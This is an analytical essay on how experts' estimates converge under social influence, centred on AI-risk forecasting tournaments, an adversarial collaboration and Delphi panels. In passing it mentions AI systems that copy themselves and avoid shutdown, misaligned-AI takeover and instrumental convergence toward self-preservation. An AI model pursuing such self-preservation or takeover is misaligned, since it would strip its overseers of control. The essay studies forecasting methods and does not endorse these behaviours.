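A group's first answers also affect whether unequal influence helps it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, modelled a group's final answer as a mixture of one influential person's estimate and the plain average:

final answer = ω × influential person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all first estimates

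ω ranges from 0, where everyone counts equally, to 1, where one person decides. If the first answers are roughly symmetrical and centred near the truth, raising ω only discards other people's information. But if a few people overestimate enormously, the plain average may be far too high. An influential person chosen at random is unlikely to be one of those few, so their influence usually pulls the average back towards more typical answers.

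Almaatouq and colleagues then reanalysed 687 group estimates from four experiments with 2,885 participants. For each question, they calculated how much better a skewed, long-tailed distribution fitted the first answers than a symmetrical one did. Interaction was more likely to improve a group's estimate when the skewed distribution fitted better, and tended to make it worse when the symmetrical one did. However, the four experiments included those by Lorenz, Gürçay and Becker and their colleagues, so this is a new explanation of largely familiar data. The benefit of unequal influence also depends on using the arithmetic mean. Organisers who take the median already avoid most of the distortion from extreme answers, without giving anyone extra influence.

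In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) preregistered their predictions and tested a related idea on new data. They randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20, and each group answered one question. In 100 groups, people discussed the question in a chatroom for three minutes, and in the other 100 they exchanged only numbers over five rounds.

The researchers predicted that a discussion's effect would depend on φ, the share of people whose first answer is on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, φ is the chance that the most influential person pulls the mean in the right direction. For the five experts in the earlier example, whose mean is 15.6%, φ is two-fifths if the best-supported probability is 20% and three-fifths if it is 5%.

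Discussion made the mean more accurate in 69% of groups when φ was above one-half, but in only 40% when it was below. Groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the mean as the correct answer. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else, so their influence had little to do with what they knew.

When groups exchanged only numbers, φ made little difference. But the exchange improved the mean in only 45% of groups, which is not significantly different from chance. This makes the small average gain in the 2017 experiment look less dependable, though it does not refute that experiment. Becker and colleagues did confirm the mechanism behind the gain. Groups improved when their less accurate members revised more, and got worse when their more accurate members did. The 2017 gain therefore depended on less accurate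 members revising more, which does not always happen.

### From jars of candy to the risk of catastrophe

Participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, and they had a minute or two to estimate quantities with known answers. Two results should still apply to a panel of AI specialists. Narrowing the spread of estimates will make individuals more accurate on average as long as the mean gets no worse, and the spread will probably fall by more than the group's error.

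It is less clear whether a panel's aggregate would become more accurate. When specialists estimate a date, as they do for AI timelines, researchers can eventually measure the errors of the mean and median and check whether the true date fell within the panel's range. These measures do not work in the same way for a single probability, such as the war panel's forecast, because one outcome can barely test it. Checking whether the range contained the truth makes no sense for a probability, because the outcome counts as 0% or 100% and almost every panel's range would miss it.

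The percentage questions in the 2017 experiment only partly address this problem. They show that feedback can help with answers that must lie between 0% and 100%, but participants were estimating what share of a picture had some feature, and they could look at the picture again after seeing other answers. Specialists have nothing comparable to check when they reconsider the probability of an AI catastrophe.

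The pattern of feedback can also move an AI risk panel's estimate in a predictable direction without making it more accurate. In the 2017 experiment, people who estimated quantities usually started with a median that was too low and a mean that was higher, so moving towards the mean tended to make the median more accurate. Estimates of AI risk also often have a mean above the median, so showing panelists the mean would probably raise their median too. Experimenters know that the higher figure is usually closer to the truth when people estimate the number of candies in a jar, but nobody knows whether this is true of AI risk.

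The outcome then depends on whether the better-informed panelists revise less. Specialists have an advantage over students because they know different things and may recognise when a question falls within their own field. But they have never found out whether their past estimates of catastrophe were right, so they have had little chance to learn when to trust their own judgment. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve a group's estimate, which is sensible if those who resist know more. But if they are defending a public position, as the interest-group representatives on Makkonen and colleagues' policy panel may have been, the method would favour the people who stand to lose most by changing their minds.

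## Debates between AI-risk forecasters who disagree

In most of the experiments so far, people's answers moved closer together after they saw one another's. Two projects on AI risk produced very little convergence, even though the participants argued for weeks or months and the organisers of one project paid them to be persuasive. Anyone who claims that exchanging views forces agreement has to explain these two results.

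### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The experts worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks to humanity in general.

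Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two groups debated and revised again. Finally, the merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their forecasts one last time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

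The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. For questions with later dates, they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written rationales, and the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

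The table gives the final medians for AI that Hadshar reported in a write-up with the institute. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
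| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" over a tournament in which participants debated for months, with the largest disagreement about AI. A journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

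The two groups disagree more about extinction by 2100 than by 2030 when the gap is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured as a ratio. The gap grows from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100, while the ratio shrinks from 200:1 to about 8:1. The 2030 ratio deserves some caution because it compares one chance in a million with one in five thousand, and few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart.

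The medians also hide much disagreement within each group. In the first stage, at least one superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, according to a reply from the institute's staff under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. At every stage, at least one other put it at zero.

Attrition makes the lack of convergence a little harder to interpret. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Yet the final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters and about 30 of the 32 AI experts, which suggests that the organisers kept counting dropouts' last forecasts. Anyone who left before the teams merged could not respond to the other side, so the final figures may understate how far the remaining participants moved.

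### Paying people to predict one another

A question about 2100 won't resolve in the forecasters' lifetimes, so an organiser can't reward them for accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed instead splitting skilled forecasters into two independent teams, asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and giving larger prizes for closer predictions.

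If forecasters are rewarded for predicting another team's answer, and they expect that team to research the question carefully, their best guess is whatever careful research would show, so they should do the research themselves. But other strategies can work equally well. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone.

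Working hard becomes the only stable outcome if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes that people who work hard reach the same answer. The last condition is reasonable for many questions but fits AI risk poorly, because two people who have both worked hard may expect their estimates to differ by a factor of a hundred.

The method can also penalise people for what they know. Suppose a specialist thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 20%. She expects the other team's median to be 20% if it finds the evidence behind her view and 3% if it doesn't, and she gives it a one in four chance of finding it. If the prize falls with the square of the error, her best answer is 7.25%, even though she believes 20% and thinks the team will most likely say 3%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of fifty people has an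 independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This helps when the evidence is something like an article in an obscure language, but not when it is an argument that the other team has read and rejected.

The experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but limited. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a standard rule that rewards closeness to the actual outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group that had no reason to feel accountable for its answers. In a second study, they used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The questions concerned events that were under way or would soon be over, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

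The tournament used the method in a way that put less pressure on participants to conform. They gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. An expert who believed the risk was 20% could say so and still win the prize by predicting everyone else's lower figures. But the prize did not directly reward good long-range forecasts, so the organisers had to hope that participants who predicted each other well would also understand the risks.

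The people who did best at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Hadshar allows that superforecasters' higher scores at predicting other people's forecasts might justify giving their lower risk estimates more weight, if people who are good at this are also good at predicting events. Some evidence suggests they are, over short periods. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they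 may simply have known how their colleagues think.

People also tend to use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's, which would lower the score of anyone with an unusual view, whether or not the view was correct. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. This tendency can't fully explain the scores, however. If people merely assumed that others agreed with them, the best scores should have gone to those nearest the median, but the top-scoring superforecasters gave forecasts well below it. The score rewards insight into other forecasters, and it is unknown whether it also rewards insight into AI. An organiser who published the scores during a tournament would give participants a reason to copy the typical view.

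### Eight weeks between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023. The main findings appear in the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

There were 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. They were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the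 median concerned participant for 31.

The forecasters were asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
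| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The gap between concerned and skeptical participants' estimates fell by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Even the smaller figure overstates the debate's effect, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three would presumably have made the same revision without meeting a skeptic.

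Much of the work went into finding cruxes: questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said a real demonstration would make them more concerned, which theoretical arguments had not done. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years went by without one.

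The institute calculated that the answer to this question would narrow the gap between the pair of participants in the middle of the range from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. One reason to expect a small change, even from one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks, is that a rational estimate already allows for what the forecaster expects to learn. In the institute's example, a concerned participant at 25% thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and the weighted average is still 25%.

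Two forecasters who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can expect the answer to a forecasting question to bring them closer on average only if they also disagree about how likely the event in that question is. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a dangerous demonstration at 60%, while a skeptic puts them at 1% and 20%. The skeptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 3.37% if the demonstration happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Given the concerned participant's 60%, they expect the skeptic to end up at about 2.2% on average. They expect no average change in their own estimate, so they expect the gap to narrow by 1.2 points out of 24, or about 5%. If both had given the demonstration the same chance, neither would expect the gap to narrow on average, however strongly each planned to react.

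A low figure can therefore mean that two people expect much the same things to happen by 2030 but disagree about what comes afterwards, not necessarily that they are stubborn. This seems to be part of the explanation here. Commonly discussed topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak cruxes. In the earlier tournament, too, participants agreed considerably more about near-term developments in AI than about its risks.

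The two camps were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about misalignment and research on preventing it, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A breakthrough in alignment research might reassure the concerned participants considerably but barely affect the skeptics, who had never thought misalignment very likely to kill everyone.

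### Why the camps stayed apart

Too little effort can't be the main explanation for the results of both the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, though more effort might still help. It is a plausible explanation for the tournament's result. Some participants recalled that, by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Long comment threads may also have been a poor way to work through a complicated disagreement. But the adversarial collaboration had fewer people, video calls and many hours of work per person, and its participants could summarise the other camp's arguments well.

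#### Different ideas about long-run change

The best-supported explanation is that the camps started from different views of how the world changes. Skeptics tended to assume that change is usually slow, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread species unlikely. Concerned participants started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival drove many large mammals extinct. Neither starting point follows from a fact the other side had missed. The agreement theorems assume a shared prior, which rules out such differences.

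The forecasts for longer periods fit this explanation. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some of this agreement may come from the wider set of outcomes rather than the longer period.

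A survey after the tournament allows a cleaner comparison. Respondents considered the risk of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
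| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Settling when AGI arrives would thus remove only a modest part of the disagreement. Giving it another century to do harm removes much more. Superforecasters apparently thought that even very capable AI would take a long time to become lethal, if it ever did. (The first row comes from the tournament itself, which asked specifically about extinction caused by AI, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the others.)

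#### Distrust of the other camp's expertise

The concerned participants look far more open-minded than the skeptics when updates are measured in probability, but the contrast mostly disappears in log-odds. A skeptic at 0.1% who gave a concerned participant's 25% a weight of just one-twentieth would have moved to about 1.3%. The skeptics finished at 0.12%, so by this standard they gave the other camp's view almost no weight, while the concerned participants moved a fifth of the way towards the skeptics. In log-odds, the skeptics moved 3% of the way and the concerned participants 5%.

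Each camp had some reason to distrust the other. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and there was little evidence that their skill extended to AI or to the end of the century. The experts knew more about AI but had no comparable record of accurate forecasts. The concerned were also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which skeptics doubted were useful for forecasting. A colleague's long experience with such arguments therefore gave skeptics little reason to change their forecasts.

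The participants knew about the disagreement before they joined, so weak updating doesn't prove distrust. A skeptic's opening estimate of 0.1% may already have taken into account that many AI specialists think the risk is far higher.

#### Loyalty and pressure within a camp

Social pressure is usually blamed for too much agreement, but it can also keep two camps apart when forecasters conform to their own side. An expert whose colleagues have built their careers on the danger of AI may suffer for saying that the risk is 0.1%, while a superforecaster who says 25% may worry about seeming gullible to peers who pride themselves on sober estimates.

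Measuring the spread of the whole panel could easily miss convergence within each camp. Suppose three skeptics say 1%, 2% and 3%, three concerned experts say 20%, 30% and 40%, and everyone moves halfway to the median of their own camp. The standard deviation within each camp halves, but the standard deviation across all six people falls only from 15.2 to 14.3 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the second figure would conclude that hardly anyone had been influenced. The tournament's design made this kind of convergence possible, since participants spent their first period of discussion within their own camp and had time to settle on a common position before meeting the other side.

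The most direct evidence comes from the adversarial collaboration. For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is more likely to reflect informational influence than normative influence, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something important. That is plausible, but it raises the question of why people trust mainly their own camp, and the institute says it has not yet separated the two kinds of influence.

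Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other about AI risk, so the dispute isn't simply between forecasters and experts. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. The two events are defined differently, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Forecasters may be influenced by the people they associate with, or Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI.

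#### Choosing people because they disagree

The adversarial collaboration recruited people who disagreed strongly, so its limited convergence may not be typical of experts in general. People who have already heard the objections to an extreme view and kept it are likely to keep it again. But selecting for extreme views can also increase convergence, because extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again. This could explain some of the small convergence that did occur.

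Selection of this kind is a weaker explanation for the disagreement in the tournament, which did not choose superforecasters for their views on AI. Its experts were less neutral, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement are more likely than most to take AI risk seriously. Experts recruited elsewhere might have started closer to the superforecasters. Recruitment could therefore explain some of the initial gap, but not why it didn't shrink after months of argument.

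#### Arguments that everyone already knew

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard University event on the dangers of AI. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Self-described experts were the only group in which everyone who changed their estimate lowered it. The newcomers' revisions fit the idea that arguments inform people most the first time they hear them, though the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the mood at the event. The experts' revisions suggest that informed people can still find something new in a discussion.

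AI specialists also do not necessarily know the case for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. This idea is central to many arguments for concern. A panel of such experts would have much more to learn from exchanging rationales than the participants in the adversarial collaboration, who had read the background material and could state each other's case.

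This explanation complements the one about long-run change. Once people have heard the main arguments, their remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give them, and that depends on assumptions that no single argument is likely to overturn.

#### Looking for confirmation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues instead suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because nobody could embarrass them with the answer. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

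That pattern can also arise without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Bias would be easier to establish if the same people dismissed good counterarguments on long-range questions but accepted equally good ones on short-range questions. Participants' overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, because those estimates could be checked within months and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate.

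### Whom the others should have followed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on four tests of AI.

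| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one success for the experts than to four. The evidence for the experts is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent results would have given. It still suggests that the superforecasters should have moved towards the experts on the pace of AI, and that the experts should have moved further in the direction they already leaned.

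On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, but the results leave open whether the AI experts understood their field better or shared a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

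Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

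This evidence doesn't settle which camp was right about catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. That finding also weakens the case for preferring the low estimates of participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts, because that case assumed they were more accurate in general.

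The experts' better record on AI progress should have moved the superforecasters somewhat, and the survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how far. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If the pace of progress had made them certain of it, their answers imply a median extinction risk by 2100 of about 1%. That is more than four times their original estimate, but still half of the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI would arrive. To go further, the superforecasters would have needed a reason to trust the experts about what very capable AI would do, and no question that had resolved by 2025 tested that.

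## Round-based panels on AI risk

Several recent panels on AI risk have collected answers in rounds, much as the Delphi experiments did. Unlike the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, they did not require members to argue with anyone. These panels should be useful for studying why AI experts' answers converge, but their organisers have published little about what happened between rounds.

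### The largest panel

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. Panelists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question where they all chose their top three concerns from the full list.

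For each risk, panelists spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Panelists did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

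The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
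| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new measures, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These figures are far higher than the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. However, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 times Saeri and colleagues' threshold of a million people.

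MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, lists the result for the 18 risks as its first takeaway. An average can be 10% or more even when most of the panel gave lower estimates, so the result does not show that most experts put each of those risks that high.

The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities shows roughly how much the experts disagreed. With 120 experts, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since a probability can't be below zero, some panelists must have given very high estimates. Suppose that 90 of them said 8% and 30 said 62%. The average would be 21.5% and the interval about 17% to 26%, close to the published figures, yet three-quarters of the panel would have put the risk below 10%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the typical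 expert's estimate was probably well below the average.

### Agreement about ratings and disagreement about catastrophe

Panelists also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. In the main text, Saeri and colleagues count a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, a discrepancy that could change some results. For example, if 55 of 100 panelists choose 4, 20 choose 3, 17 choose 5 and 8 choose 2, the rating is a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

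The rule can also make agreement look stronger at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, at least half the panel must have chosen 5, so the panel nearly always meets the supplement's second condition. A median of 3 is possible even if only a quarter of the panel chose 3. This may partly explain why the panel reached a consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". (The first condition works the other way, because answers within one point of 5 can only be 4 or 5, while those within one point of 3 can be 2, 3 or 4.)

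Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to severity. Their usual thresholds are designed for single ratings, but panelists rated severity by spreading 100 points across five levels. The study had good reason to ask for distributions, since a single level would have hidden how uncertain each expert was. Without a consensus rule, however, it never tested whether the panel agreed about the probability of catastrophe.

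Reducing each distribution to one number would not have solved the problem. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the study's results, calculates expected severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. An expert who is certain of substantial harm scores 3, as does one who gives negligible and catastrophic harm a 50% chance each. Two experts can therefore have the same expected severity but very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

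The panel's answers followed a milder version of this pattern. Estimates of expected severity clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues call these "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve them, though the 2023 collaboration on AI risk barely narrowed the gap between its two camps.

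### What the published results leave out

Before revising their answers, panelists saw the other experts' anonymous comments, with a summary above them, and histograms of the panel's answers. In the example Saeri and colleagues published, on misalignment, a language model had written the summary. It covered both experts who expected serious harm and experts who doubted that AI systems have goals. But anyone who read only the summary was relying on the model to pick out the best arguments.

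This feedback was much richer than a median, and panelists could learn from one another through it. Saeri and colleagues chose the Delphi method partly because they expected it to allow such learning while limiting conformity. Testing that expectation requires comparing the rounds, but neither the paper nor the supplement gives the averages or the spread from earlier rounds, and the online chart covers only the third. The published results therefore do not show whether the panel converged or why.

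It is also unclear how many times panelists could revise their severity estimates. The paper describes feedback before rounds two and three, but the supplement labels its example of severity feedback as from round three only and its example of vulnerability feedback as from both rounds.

Anyone who compares the rounds will have to allow for the pre-filled answers, which made keeping an answer easier than changing it. A small fall in the spread would therefore be weak evidence that panelists resisted the group, while a large fall would be more striking than the same fall on a blank form.

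Attrition is a smaller problem than in many Delphi studies, since 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Many of them became co-authors of the paper, which may have encouraged them to finish. But Saeri and colleagues do not compare the first-round answers of the 58 who left with those of the experts who stayed, so readers cannot tell whether dissenters were more likely to leave.

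As a rough calculation, suppose that 24 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities dropped out, and that the published 21.5% covers only the 96 who remained. Including the dropouts would lower the figure to 19.2% if their average estimate had been 10%, and raise it to 27.2% if it had been 50%. Losses on this scale could move the estimate by several points, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

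### Who answered which questions

Letting panelists choose which risks to estimate kept out uninformed guesses, but it meant that a different group estimated each risk. The number of experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Panelists gave both environmental harm and dangerous capabilities an average 12% chance of causing catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place. Because the groups differed, the matching averages don't show that panelists compared the two risks and judged them equally dangerous.

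Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than other experts do. The question about top concerns gives a partial check, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but only 20th in expected severity, so a risk's rank can change considerably depending on who is asked and which question they answer. The specialists seem to have been less worried about overreliance than the panel as a whole, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

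Self-selection also affects the feedback. An expert on environmental harm saw a histogram based on at most 33 other people, who had all chosen the same subject. If specialists tend to overestimate the risk they study, the histogram would make that shared error look like independent confirmation.

Changes between rounds are harder to interpret because the results are reported as means. A mean can fall when a few panelists move their high estimates closer to the rest, even if nobody has learned anything about AI. Publishing each round's median as well would help distinguish this from a general shift in opinion.

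### What panelists wrote about changing their minds

Panelists' comments are the best published evidence of why they revised their ratings. Some said the other panelists had changed their view. One raised a rating of education's vulnerability to networks of AI agents from "minimally" to "highly", agreeing with other experts' comments and explaining that schools hold sensitive records and often lack the staff to oversee such systems. Another gave more weight to severe harm after reading comments about competitive pressure, reasoning that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

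Other panelists knew they were in the minority and kept their ratings. "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", wrote one who thought every group was highly vulnerable to false information. At least one made a revision that pressure to conform cannot explain, moving away from the panel by raising some vulnerability ratings because the others seemed to be underestimating the danger.

These comments show that some panelists engaged with the arguments, but not how many did. Saeri and colleagues chose three to five excerpts for each risk, partly because they were clear and concrete. Someone who moved their answer towards the histogram to avoid standing out would have had little reason to write a comment, and even less to admit why they moved. The excerpts are therefore much more likely to include learning than conformity, however common each was among panelists.

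The comments also suggest that panelists sometimes interpreted the same question differently. One thought that AI-enabled fraud already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five-year period. This reading adds up ordinary losses, so an expert who held the same views about fraud but pictured a single disaster could give a much lower probability. Another panelist asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale did not cover.

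The responsibility ratings had a similar problem. One panelist rated regulators low on responsibility for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Others rated regulators high because only they can set binding rules. These panelists may have disagreed only about what "responsible" means. If so, agreeing on a definition could have brought their ratings together without changing anyone's mind about AI.

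### Smaller panels of human experts

Two 2025 studies asked narrower questions about how AI could help cybercriminals, and both gave experts two rounds. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later repeated them with language models and compared the results. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz who ran the Zurich experiment.)

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with an AI model's help. They described the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve from a set of hacking challenges. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, and their estimates were higher when the model could solve harder tasks.

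Murray and colleagues used two panels, and according to Lorenz and Fritz the panels' average estimates differed by a mean of 16.6 percentage points across five tasks. The second panel's estimates were consistently lower. A reader who saw only one panel could easily have mistaken agreement within it for agreement among cybersecurity experts in general. Differences in membership or early discussion could have produced the gap. A second panel is a good check on convergence because it cannot conform to the first panel's answers if it never sees them.

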